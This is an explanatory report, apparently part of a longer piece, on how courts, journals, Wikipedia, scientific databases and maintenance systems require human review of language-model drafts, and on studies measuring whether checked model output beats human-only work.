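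Adding signatures to a document can make each signer feel safer even if nobody does any extra checking. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a lawyer left the citation checking to a colleague, although both had signed and certified the filing. The court fined each of them $3,000. In Wyoming, a judge fined the lawyer who drafted a defective brief $3,000 and the others who signed it $1,000 each.

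### Should lawyers have to disclose that they used AI?

The National Law Review reports that a growing number of judges in Manhattan have their own rules on AI. One bans it during virtual conferences and hearings, even for taking notes. Others require lawyers to name the tool they used and mark the passages it generated. The most common rule requires lawyers to certify either that no AI was used or that someone reviewed the AI-generated content for accuracy.

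In March 2026 the state's Unified Court System opposed compulsory disclosure. Its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in effect since 1 June 2026, states that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose that they used AI, because the duty to file accurate papers is the same either way. Judges may instead adopt a model rule under which anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper certifies, by signing it, that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

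Disclosure shows the judge and the other side where to look for errors, which could help an overworked court. But it relies on the honesty of the people it is meant to catch, and it invites suspicion of lawyers who used AI carefully. It would also have achieved little in Kansas, where four of the five signers did not know there was anything to disclose. A certificate mostly repeats a promise lawyers already make by signing. Joe and Kula signed two briefs they had not read, and they probably would not have read an extra sentence at the end either. The certificate's main use may be to make it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance afterwards.

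### Authors and invented references

Academic publishers also require a responsible person, through their definition of an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship, including agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Its recommendations exclude chatbots as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in every field, gives much the same reason and adds that a model cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences because it is not a legal entity.

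Both bodies base their rules on whether a model can be held responsible for its work, not on how well it writes, so better writing alone would not change the rules.

Unlike the New York courts, the medical editors require authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. They are also less strict about shared work. An author must be able to say which colleague is responsible for which part, and must have confidence in the integrity of the others' contributions. A statistician who never opened the reference list could probably meet that standard, whereas Cooper's trust in his colleagues did not excuse him under Rule 11. The standards differ because every lawyer on a case ought to be able to check a court brief, while a medical paper may combine skills that no single author has.

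arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has told authors since 2023 that each of them is fully responsible for a paper's contents, including any incorrect references from an AI tool. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions clearly show that they did not check a model's output, for example by including invented references. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, warned authors for its 2026 meeting that invented references could get a paper rejected without further review.

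Invented references are easy to detect because software can search for their titles and find no match. The same search won't catch a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it. If publishers punish only what software can detect, authors may check only that their references exist.

### When European law drops the label

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. They don't have to disclose it if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article applies from 2 August 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

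A newspaper could therefore publish a model's draft about a city budget without a label if an editor had reviewed it and the newspaper took responsibility for it. A website that posted the same draft unread would have to label it. The reasoning is similar to New York's, because someone's responsibility for the text replaces a notice about how it was written. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to review their drafts, since many would prefer to avoid the label.

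Article 50(4) does not define how thorough the review must be. An editor who reads a text for style and libel has reviewed it in an ordinary sense, but has done far less than one who reads and verifies every source. Article 50(4) also does not require a named person to vouch for the facts, because a company can hold the editorial responsibility. Without a label, readers cannot tell whether a journalist wrote the text or an editor checked a model's draft line by line or only skimmed it. They may lose little by this, since a label would not show them what supports the text either.

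### When a company signs

Consultants often publish under a firm's name, with no equivalent of a lawyer's signature. Deloitte Australia had to submit a corrected version of a government report in October 2025, after the original was found to cite research papers and a court judgment that did not exist. The corrected version disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o. According to 정, Deloitte removed 14 of the 141 references and refunded part of its fee.

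Checking a small sample would probably have exposed the problem. If all 14 references were invented, someone who looked up 20 of the 141 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Finding one would have given Deloitte a strong reason to check the rest before the client saw the report.

In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026) that a publication by KPMG, another of the largest consultancies, was full of AI hallucinations. The publication was about AI, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the errors.

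Companies have had little success blaming the software. In 2024 Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for the wrong information it had given a customer. The argument failed, and the airline was held responsible for the chatbot as it would be for anything else on its website. Holding the company responsible may help a customer who needs compensation more than naming an individual employee would. But a refund after publication does not help officials who have already relied on a false reference.

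정 warns companies against review that consists of pressing an approval button. The button leaves a record suggesting that someone reviewed the document, and if nobody did, the record makes the company's negligence easier to see. The column recommends deciding in advance who checks what, and against which source, and giving that person the power to reject a draft. The company would fully check documents that leave the company or settle legal rights, and spot-check internal papers. It would also record the tool, the request, the sources consulted and the corrections made. This record resembles the provenance record for Kalai's dissertation title, but it is meant to protect the company in a lawsuit.

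### Do people comply?

The best-known evidence is a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher. It lists cases around the world in which a court dealt with material that AI had made up, including cases brought by people without a lawyer. It listed 509 cases in early November 2025 and 709 on 24 December, and passed 1,000 in the first half of 2026.

This shows at least that the failures are not confined to a few eccentric lawyers. It does not show that signers are becoming more careless, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. If lawyers filed a million AI-assisted briefs in one year and courts found invented citations in one of every 2,000, that would make 500 cases. If lawyers filed three million such briefs the next year and were twice as careful, halving the error rate, courts would still find 750 cases, 50% more than the year before.

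The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard people look. In Kansas, the opposing lawyers noticed the false citations. Nothing in the court's list of filings flagged the problem, and Robinson learned of it only when she read the papers several months later. If the opposing lawyers had been less diligent, the case might never have entered anyone's database. Opposing lawyers may not always catch false citations. The National Law Review describes a Mississippi case in which filings from both sides contained invented citations. The judge penalised all four lawyers, cancelled the trial and barred two of the lawyers from the court for two years. As more lawyers learn to look for invented citations, and as software for finding them improves, the number of recorded cases will rise even if the number of invented citations does not.

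The totals also depend on what each source counted, and over what period and place. A law review article cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had found just over 40 cases of lawyers citing nonexistent decisions, and a tracker of federal judges' orders on AI listed 59 in January 2026, by which time Charlotin had more than 700. All three sources miss errors that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote anything down, so the totals are best read as a minimum.

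Some judges, like some lawyers, have signed without checking. Straight Arrow News reports that in 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings full of errors after failing to verify AI output. No opposing party reviews a judge's draft before it becomes a ruling, so the judge's own check matters more.

For research papers, there is at least a rough rate of invented references. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, searched the papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, and reported invented references in about 50 of more than 4,800, or roughly 1%. GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors, and some may be human mistakes, since a mangled reference can look like an invented one. But the search would have missed real papers cited for claims they do not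 support. All the papers had passed peer review, which suggests that reviewers seldom look up references either. The figure comes from one field whose members use language models heavily, and it may not hold for medicine or history.

To get a comparable figure for the courts, someone would have to look up every citation in a random sample of briefs, which would be tedious but not especially difficult. If 10 out of 1,000 briefs contained an invented case, the rate would be about 1%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Repeating this each year would show whether penalties and certificates were making any difference. Charlotin's total cannot show that because it cannot include lawyers who looked up their cases after reading about someone else's fine.

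Even a good error rate would not quite measure compliance. Courts require lawyers to read what they cite, but a brief can be free of errors even if nobody who signed it read the cases. The Kansas lawyers came to Robinson's attention only because ChatGPT's citations were wrong. If ChatGPT had supplied real cases that supported the argument, the same five people could have signed the two briefs with as little checking, and no court would have known. Invented citations may therefore become rarer because models improve, even if signers check no more than before. To tell whether better models or more checking caused a decline, one would need to know what the signers looked up, which is a good reason to follow the National Law Review's advice that lawyers consider keeping a record of their verification.

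## How do encyclopedias and scientific databases keep proposals apart from accepted facts?

Encyclopedias and databases can store the result of a check beside each statement, where readers can see it, unlike a lawyer's research notes, which usually stay in her own files. Or they can refuse text written by a language model, as English Wikipedia now does in nearly all cases, even if a person has checked the text. The Cell Ontology, a reference list of cell types, and several newer systems accept such text but treat it as a draft until a person approves it.

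### How Wikipedia came to ban model-written text

English Wikipedia at first let its volunteer editors use a model if they took full responsibility for the result. Lawyers work under much the same rule, but a judge reads a brief before acting on it. Most Wikipedia edits appear on the site immediately and other volunteers review them afterwards, if at all, so an editor who pasted in an unread draft published it before anyone had checked it. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put in enough effort that others don't have to clean up after them. Models strain this contract because one person can generate an article in a minute and leave someone else with an hour of checking references.

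In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors made AI-generated articles easier to delete. Deletion normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. The new rule lets an administrator skip the discussion if an article contains wording from a chatbot's reply to its user, or if its references are false. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one supporter argued that the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem unless others can delete it just as quickly. As an example of false references, Slashdot's summary of the same title describes a computer science article that cites research on beetles.

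Wikipedia's rule on large language models (LLMs) applies to "LLM-generated pages without human review", so it targets the missing review rather than the use of a model. A leftover line such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" suggests that nobody reviewed the page, because anyone who had read it once would have removed the line. But an editor could remove it without checking anything else and escape the rule.

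On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles, and many editors saw it as a placeholder (Adair, 2026). On 20 March 2026, the editors replaced it with a ban on using models to generate or rewrite any article content. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and support was overwhelming.

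The editors gave two main reasons. The first is that models' text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, which require, among other things, that readers can check claims against published sources. The second is the workload. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* described a growing number of administrative reports about models and said that editors "were being overwhelmed". Better models would weaken the first reason more than the second, because volunteers would still need longer to check an article than someone else needed to generate it.

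The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors who do this must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, remove any hallucinations and check the original article's sources.

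In both cases the editor can compare the model's output with an existing text, so an unwanted addition is much easier to find than an invented fact in a new article, though not always easy. According to the guideline, models can go beyond the request and change the meaning until the cited sources no longer support the text. A copyedit that dropped "probably" from a sentence about Adam Kalai's dissertation would do this. The first exception also seems to have narrowed within days. On 23 March, Adair quoted a version that allowed "refinements", but the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published on 27 March, allows only "basic copyedits".

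### Removing text without proving it wrong

The ban left the question of what to do with the model-written text already on the site. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of someone's contributions without reviewing them one by one. The contributions must match, in timing and pattern, edits that very likely came from a model. One of the following must also be true of the person who made them:

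- Wikipedia has blocked them for using AI, and they have had time to appeal, usually about a week.
- They are inactive, meaning no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days.
- They have disclosed their use of AI and agreed to the clean-up.
- Other editors have agreed on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

If that person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can mark the whole article for deletion. If nobody removes the mark within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article.

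Anyone can restore the removed text, but only by taking responsibility for it. They must closely review all of the restored content and its sources, rework it where necessary, and persuade any editors who object that it belongs in the encyclopedia. This describes sign-off much more fully than Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act does, since it names what a reviewer has to check. It also reverses Wikipedia's usual default, which is to keep text until someone finds fault with it.

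Removing a blocked editor's additions from Wikipedia without checking them also removes correct text. Suppose the editor added 400 passages, of which 40 are wrong. At ten minutes a passage, a volunteer would need about 67 hours to check them all. Removing all 400 takes far less time, but readers lose 360 correct passages until someone checks and restores them. This is easier to defend in an article about an obscure village than in one about a common medicine, where the missing passage might be a warning.

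The rules also depend on recognising a model's writing. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, by Wiki Education, which trains new contributors, describes signs its staff noticed in the first half of 2025, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Human writers can produce the same signs. The ban also can't keep out all model-written text, and the people most likely to evade it are those who edit the draft well enough to remove the signs. Wiki Education did not consider AI use necessarily a problem, and its staff mainly checked whether the citations were real, which, as with research papers, detects only invented sources.

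### From ticket to accepted term in the Cell Ontology

A scientific database can afford to be more permissive if nothing enters it before review. The Cell Ontology gives each type of cell an identifier, a name, a definition and links to related terms. It had 3,228 terms in December 2025, and large collections of cell data require contributors to label their data with them, so a wrong definition can mislead people who never open the ontology itself. Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2025), in *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, describe how a new term gets in:

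1. An editor or an outside contributor opens a ticket, which is a public request. The form asks for a name, synonyms, a definition with references, the part of the body where the cell occurs, and the contributor's researcher ID.
2. An editor decides whether the term belongs in the ontology and which questions remain open.
3. If the ticket needs more evidence, the editor has a model search the literature and draft a definition with references. The editor checks the references and removes claims that they don't support.
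4. Once the ticket is complete, an AI agent, GitHub Copilot, writes the change in the ontology's formal language and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it takes effect.
5. Software tests the change for structural and logical errors.
6. A curator reviews the pull request, has the agent correct it if necessary, and merges it into the ontology.

A proposed change to the ontology stays in a ticket or pull request until it is merged, so it needs no special label. Contributors and editors can also see a readable summary of how the change would affect the rest of the ontology, which helps because a single new link can reclassify dozens of other terms.

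The automatic tests can catch errors that a person might overlook. An earlier version of the ontology placed all taste receptor cells in the tongue, but insects have these cells and no tongue. The ontology now records which animals have which cells, so software can flag this kind of contradiction before a change is added. But the tests only find statements that conflict with something already in the ontology. If a model invented a function for a newly discovered cell, the cell's definition could pass every test.

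The editors' own reading therefore matters most in step 3, when they still have the references in front of them. By step 6, the formal change may look correct but repeat an error in the definition it came from. Tan and colleagues insist on expert review partly because earlier research found that less expert users were more likely to accept a wrong definition.

They have also built CLARA, a program that splits a definition into separate claims and compares each one with the cited papers. In a pilot on 689 claims, its precision and recall, which measure false alarms and missed cases, were both above 0.9. CLARA also uses language models, but it supplies them with the papers, which makes it a better check than having a second model judge the definition without them. The team had not yet set CLARA to run automatically on every change, and even then a recall of 0.9 would mean missing one in ten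 of the cases it was looking for.

Editors had merged 73 pull requests from Copilot by the time of the paper. That shows the process works for routine changes, but not how many drafts the curators sent back or how many errors they missed.

The ontology applies a looser standard to longer background descriptions than to definitions. A model writes the descriptions for CellGuide, a website about cell types, where experts review them. The ontology's editors then review them and reject only those that contain clear errors or merely list subtypes. They had accepted 434 of 607 (71%), although Tan and colleagues describe another 183 as waiting, which would make 617. Accepting whatever isn't clearly wrong is riskier than accepting only what a source supports, so the editors store these descriptions separately from the definitions, with a note explaining the difference.

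### Two levels of approval in SSKG Hub

Some systems store proposals and accepted facts together and use labels to tell them apart. *SSKG Hub* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for sustainability standards, the long documents that specify what companies should disclose about matters such as emissions. The platform turns each document into a knowledge graph, a network of short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the board – oversees – climate risk".

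The software first cuts the document into overlapping pieces of about 4,000 characters. Alibaba's Qwen-Max model then lists the statements in each piece, under instructions not to infer anything the text doesn't support. The platform stores each statement with its source document and, where available, the page and sentence it came from. It also records who created or changed the statement and when. These statements form the draft graph.

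Several experts can then review the same draft independently. Independence helps because an expert who sees a colleague's approval first may simply follow it. Each expert sees a statement beside its source sentence and can keep, edit or delete it, or add a missing statement. Deletion only hides a statement, so a later reviewer can restore it. A senior expert, whom He and colleagues call a meta-expert, settles the remaining disagreements, checks that the review has covered enough of the document, and certifies the graph. Guests can read and search the graph but not change it.

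Reviewers can also ask a model to check a statement. It returns a verdict, a confidence score, a quotation from the evidence and a suggestion to keep, edit or delete the statement. The model's agreement is weak evidence because the same model, Qwen-Max, produced the statement. The quotation is more useful because reviewers can compare it with the document. If the platform has stored no source sentence, reviewers should consult the document first.

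He and colleagues tested the process on one document, a guide to climate disclosures by health insurers and similar companies. The model drafted 73 statements. Twelve people with one to ten years of relevant experience reviewed them, and 49 went into the certified graph, some after edits. The other 24, almost a third, were left out as redundant, imprecise or too trivial. A redundant statement can still be true, so the share left out is not the model's error rate.

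The reviewers used their power to refuse, but nobody outside the process checked the 49 statements, so the test doesn't show how many errors remained among them. The reviewers also came from the team that built the platform, and twelve people for 73 statements is far more attention than most databases could provide. He and colleagues acknowledge automation bias and respond by leaving final authority with the experts. But Skitka's students also had final authority over their simulated aircraft, and they still followed most of the aid's wrong prompts.

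### Least certain facts first in Plant Memory

When a few reviewers have thousands of statements to check, the order of review matters. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a system for factory maintenance records that puts the statements most likely to be wrong first. The software reads technicians' notes and proposes facts about which part failed, why, and what fixed it. The notes are often short and misspelt, and in the rice plant that inspired the system they mix English with Hindi.

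The software reads mostly by fixed rules, each with a confidence score. If a note names a part and the records show that the storeroom issued one, the score is 0.92. If the software only assumes the usual failure for that part, the score is 0.55. A language model can also read the notes. When its answer differs from the rule's, the software keeps the rule's answer, lowers the score by 0.15 and records the model's suggestion, so the fact moves up the review queue.

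Raj chose this arrangement after a test on 399 invented work orders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b identified the type of failure correctly 55.4% of the time, and the rules did so 88.9% of the time. The test was biased towards the rules, because Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the program that generated the test data. The model often took the label "Preventive" literally, though the plant's staff also put it on actual breakdowns. When Raj let the model overrule the rules, 99 real failures disappeared from the records.

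A reviewer sees each proposed fact with the exact words it is based on, the field they came from and the method that produced it. The reviewer can verify, correct or reject the fact, and the software logs the decision with the reviewer's name. The reviewer can also accept all proposed facts above a chosen score at once, and the log records that too.

Reviewing the least certain facts first is efficient when errors get low scores, but an error in the original record can get a high one, because the score measures only how reliably the software read the record. If a technician types "life over" as the cause of a failure when the real cause was a lack of grease, the software copies the entry and gives it a score of 0.95. Reviewers would reach that entry near the end of the queue, and if they accepted everything above 0.9, they would mark it as verified without reading it. Something similar happened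 in Raj's test, where the system answered 23 of 28 questions about causes correctly. In two of the five it got wrong, the most common entry in the cause column was a misleading "life over".

Plant Memory has a partial remedy. When the same failure keeps recurring without a well-supported explanation, it sends a question to the technician who has worked on that machine most often. The answer can add information that is missing from the records.

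Raj had not yet tested the system with real technicians, and saw the main operational risk as whether they would be willing to verify facts. The software has no login, so the name in the log cannot prove who made the decision.

### One record in four states

Suppose a technician writes "grease nahi tha, brg jam" (there was no grease and the bearing jammed) on a work order for a grain elevator. The rules find no cause in the note, and the model proposes "inadequate lubrication" with a score of 0.70, the highest Plant Memory allows when the model fills a gap. The record holds the order number, the technician's words, the field they came from and the score. It also holds the fields below, which depend on what the reviewer does.

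| Field | Proposed | Verified | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Inadequate lubrication | Inadequate lubrication | Misalignment | Inadequate lubrication |
| Method | Model | Model | Model, edited | Model |
| Status | Proposed | Verified | Verified | Rejected |
| Reviewer and time | None | Mehta, 6 October, 14:10 | Mehta, 6 October, 14:10 | Mehta, 6 October, 14:10 |
| Weight when ranking causes | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

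Mehta, an invented reviewer, verifies the fact if the note supports it. He corrects it if he remembers that a misaligned shaft threw out the grease, and he rejects it if someone typed the note on the wrong order. Plant Memory has no separate status for a correction, so it marks the corrected fact as verified and adds "edited" to the method.

A correction needs its own evidence. If Mehta changes the cause to misalignment but the record still shows only the words about grease, the next reader will see a verified fact that the note beside it doesn't support, and might well change it back. A line explaining what Mehta saw would prevent this and help expose a false override.

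In Plant Memory, a person's approval applies only to one particular value. When Plant Memory rebuilds its database from newer files, it keeps an earlier decision only if the software still reads the same value from the record. Otherwise, an approval of one cause could end up attached to another.

The last row of the table shows how a proposal can influence people before anyone accepts it. When a planner asks why the elevator keeps failing, Plant Memory adds up the weights for each cause. Two unreviewed proposals for the same cause, at 0.70 each, total 1.40 and outrank a single verified fact, which counts as 1. The system's instructions require connected AI assistants to describe proposed facts as unverified, but a planner in a hurry may look only at the top of the list. The stricter option is to limit ordinary searches to verified facts, as Plant Memory does when it exports its data.

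### Nanopublications

A status label is easy to lose when someone copies a fact into another database. Nanopublications are a format for keeping a single scientific claim together with its history. Each has three parts:

- the assertion, which is the claim itself, in a form that software can read;
- the provenance, which records how the claim came about, such as the experiment, article or method behind it;
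- the publication information, which records who published the nanopublication, when, and usually under what licence.

For the grain elevator, the assertion would be that inadequate lubrication caused the failure. The provenance would list the technician's note and the model that read it, and the publication information would list Mehta. This separation suits a model's drafts because the model can be listed in a claim's history without being listed as the one who vouches for it. It also lets two people publish the same assertion on different evidence, or dispute it, without changing each other's records.

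Many nanopublications have an identifier calculated from their content, so readers can detect any later change. To correct one, the publisher issues a new version that refers to the old one. Anyone who has copied the old version into a database still has to look for the replacement, and many readers won't look for it.

The format records that Mehta published the claim, but not whether he read the note first. The publisher could also be a program that releases thousands of claims overnight. To separate proposals from accepted facts, a database would have to add a field for the review, stating who compared the claim with which source.

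### When approval covers a whole package

Even a well-designed record can conceal how little a person decided. Lämmel (2026), in *Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources*, gives an unusually frank account of this in a project on an ontology of programming languages and software tools. Its rules required each of 600 entries to have exactly one link to an English Wikipedia article, or a mark that no suitable article existed. At the start, 405 entries complied. A model then examined all 600 and sorted them into three groups, which people handled very differently:

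| Model's assessment | Entries | What a person reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The existing link is fine | 287 | None |
| The existing links need replacing | 204 | All, and confirmed every one |
| A link is missing | 109 | The first 10, then confirmed the rest as a package |

A person looked at 214 of the 600 assessments, or 36%. Software checked that the proposed articles existed and that the model had counted the existing links correctly, but it couldn't check whether an article was about the right thing. For example, a programming language can share its name with an island or a snake, and both have Wikipedia articles.

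Ten reviews are too few to rule out a substantial number of mistakes. If ten of the 109 proposed links were wrong, a random sample of ten would miss all of them more than a third of the time. The first ten on a list are also not a random sample, and may be easier or harder than the rest. Lämmel left the closer check of these links to a separate review component.

Lämmel did not review the 287 links that the model approved, on the assumption that someone had originally added them deliberately and that an "expert", the model, had now confirmed them. The first assumption is reasonable. But if the model wrongly approved a bad link, nobody had an occasion to notice, so omission errors would likely survive among these links.

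All 600 entries complied in the end. This improved their form, but as Lämmel points out, compliance doesn't establish that a link is suitable. A wrong link to Wikipedia does little harm and is easy to fix, so package approval may have been a sensible use of time here, but it would be hard to defend for 109 drug doses.

If all 109 links carry the same mark of human approval, later readers can't tell the ten that a person examined from the 99 accepted along with them. Plant Memory logs bulk acceptance, but its three statuses don't distinguish a fact that someone read from one that passed a threshold. A separate status such as "accepted in bulk", recorded with the sample size and the number of errors found in the sample, would take very little work to add and would let later users see which facts still need checking.

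### When the model keeps the notes

The division of labour can also be reversed. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, described an "LLM wiki", in which a person picks the sources and the model writes and maintains the notes about them.

This saves people the work they most often neglect, such as updating old pages and linking related ones. The encyclopedia editor chooses what the model reads about Adam Kalai, but not which sentences it writes. If she adds his dissertation and the model copies the wrong year from the bibliography, the error enters her notes without her accepting it. The model may then use that page to write others, and several pages could eventually repeat the wrong year.

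For private notes, this may be a reasonable tradeoff. The reader chose the sources and knows that a model wrote the pages, and a mistake mostly affects her. The risk grows when colleagues start using the notes, since they may mistake a tidy, well-linked page for one she has checked.

It is safest to treat everything in such a wiki as a proposal, however long it has been there. The wiki's advantage over a chatbot's answer from memory is that the sources are at hand. If each sentence links to the source page it came from, the editor can open the dissertation at its title page and check the year in a few seconds before she puts it in the biography.

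## Does a model's draft checked by a person contain fewer errors than human work alone?

The reviewers of SSKG Hub left out almost a third of the statements a model had drafted, but their certified graph could still contain more errors than one they built by hand. To find out, researchers need two groups to do the same work, one correcting a model's draft and the other working without it. Someone who doesn't know which group produced which version then has to compare both with the source, because a judge who knew might settle doubtful cases in favour of the method they preferred.

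The group without a model is necessary because people make mistakes too. Much of the evidence comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and combine their results. Reviewers must copy the relevant facts and figures from each study into a table, a slow and tedious task called data extraction. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) cites research that found at least one extraction error in up to 63% of the studies in such reviews.

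People also disagree with one another. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) draws on a review of 536 papers about simulated COVID-19 epidemics, in which the human reviewers agreed with each other 74% of the time on average. If researchers treat one person's table as the truth, they will count some of that person's errors as the model's.

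### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an article reports ten values that a table needs. A draft contains eight values, and six of them are right. Its precision, the share of its contents that is correct, is six out of eight, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the needed values that it gets right, is six out of ten, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

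Here it is 67%. A draft with low precision exposes the reviewer to commission errors, and one with low recall to omission errors. Omissions are harder to repair. She can check each of the eight values against the article, but to find the missing ones she has to read the article much as if she had no draft.

### The test inside six systematic reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, run inside six systematic reviews that were already under way. Each review team chose the items it needed, and two teams then extracted them separately from the same studies. On the human team, one person filled in the table and another checked it. On the other team, someone wrote instructions for Claude, Anthropic's language model, which filled in the table, and a person checked it. Claude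 therefore replaced only the person who filled in the table. The test used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than today's models.

In Gartlehner, an adjudicator compared the two teams' tables without knowing which team had produced which, looked up disagreements in the original article, and decided who was wrong and how badly. A second adjudicator reviewed those decisions, and a third settled any differences between them. The adjudicators called an error major if it could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected.

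The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and the two teams agreed on 77.2% of them (95% confidence interval 76.3% to 78.0%). The other results were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Claude's draft, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4–91.6) | 89.0% (88.3–89.6) |
| Precision | 99.2% (99.0–99.4) | 98.9% (98.6–99.1) |
| Recall | 89.4% (88.6–90.1) | 86.5% (85.7–87.3) |
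| Incorrect items | 9.0% (8.4–9.6) | 11.0% (10.4–11.7) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |

The team with Claude made roughly 190 fewer errors overall. It made only about 20 fewer major errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed items were the most common error on both teams. The team with Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. If that saving were typical, a review of 60 studies would take about 41 fewer hours.

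An earlier preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a model "can improve accuracy". The published version claims only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human work. The cautious wording fits the results better because AI assistance saved a lot of time but improved accuracy only slightly.

### Reasons for caution about a two-point difference

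The two teams consisted of different people, so one may have been more careful. The error rate also depended more on the subject of the review than on the method. Gartlehner gives preliminary results for two of the six reviews. In one, on implementing mental health programmes for children, the error rate was 5.5% with Claude and 6.5% without. In the other, on care for bereaved people, it was 13.6% with Claude and 15.4% without. The team with Claude made fewer major errors in the mental health review (1.3% against 2.0%) but more in the bereavement review (3.9% against 3.4%). Using Claude saved 72 minutes per study in the first review and 22 in the second.

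The published intervals are probably too narrow, given how much the reviews differ. They are about as wide as they would be if the 9,341 items were unrelated, but one badly written article can cause several errors at once.

The adjudicators consulted the articles only where the teams' tables disagreed, so a mistake that both teams made in the same way would have counted as correct. This makes both error rates look lower than they were but doesn't affect the difference between them. The teams disagreed on 22.8% of the items, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so on at least about 3% of the items they must have given different answers that were both acceptable. One cause was vague definitions. For example, one team might report results for everyone who entered a trial, and the other only for those who completed the treatment.

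For anyone interested in the checking itself, a more important gap is that the adjudicators saw Claude's tables only after a person had checked them. The results therefore don't show how many of Claude's errors, if any, the checker removed. To measure what share of errors a checker misses, researchers have to keep the unchecked draft or plant known errors in it.

Gartlehner also describes a smaller test of an early version of Claude without a human check. Claude handled 154 of 160 items from ten drug trials correctly. It missed four items, rounded one number wrongly and made one major error, giving a wrong dose and inventing data for a treatment group. The test also exposed 21 minor errors in the human table, such as a standard deviation of 1.1 that should have been 11.1. The trials were well reported and data scientists had helped with the set-up, which may explain why the unchecked draft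 did better than the checked drafts in the six reviews. When the researchers repeated the test four weeks later, Claude made about as many errors, but nearly all were on different items, so a reviewer could not have learned from the first round which items to check in the second.

Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data without seeing each other's tables. The human team in the six reviews used a less strict procedure, checking a single draft. A checked draft from Claude did slightly better than a checked draft from a person, but it may not do better than two people working independently.

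### Have newer models changed the result?

The closest repetition of this comparison with a recent model is still being planned. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for comparing two human-checked tables of data from 100 trials in children's medicine, one drafted by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one by a person. An adjudicator who doesn't know which method produced each table will judge the disagreements and, as before, will not check items on which the teams agree. The researchers will also test whether Claude gives the same answers a week and a month later, and whether it can find its own errors when asked.

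Other recent tests have no group working without a model. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* compared 51,352 extracted data points with tables that people had already completed. Median accuracy was 100%, and median completeness was 92%. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* compared the two newer models in its title with a table that two medical students and a resident made from eight orthopaedic studies. Both tests count the human tables as correct by definition, so neither could have shown that a model, or a person using one, did better than people alone.

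They are more useful for showing what kind of error remains. The first suggests that the values a model gives are now nearly always right, and that it more often leaves something out, especially from studies with many subgroups or a lot of data. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, found the same imbalance in three older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini, which had high precision but poor recall.

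In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the model needed an average of 4.5 minutes per article, the model and a human checker together needed 64.5, and people working alone needed about 240. Checking therefore took 60 of the 64.5 minutes. A faster model wouldn't shorten the checking, so it could save at most another 4.5 minutes. Larger savings would have to come from checking less.

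### When a model checks the facts first

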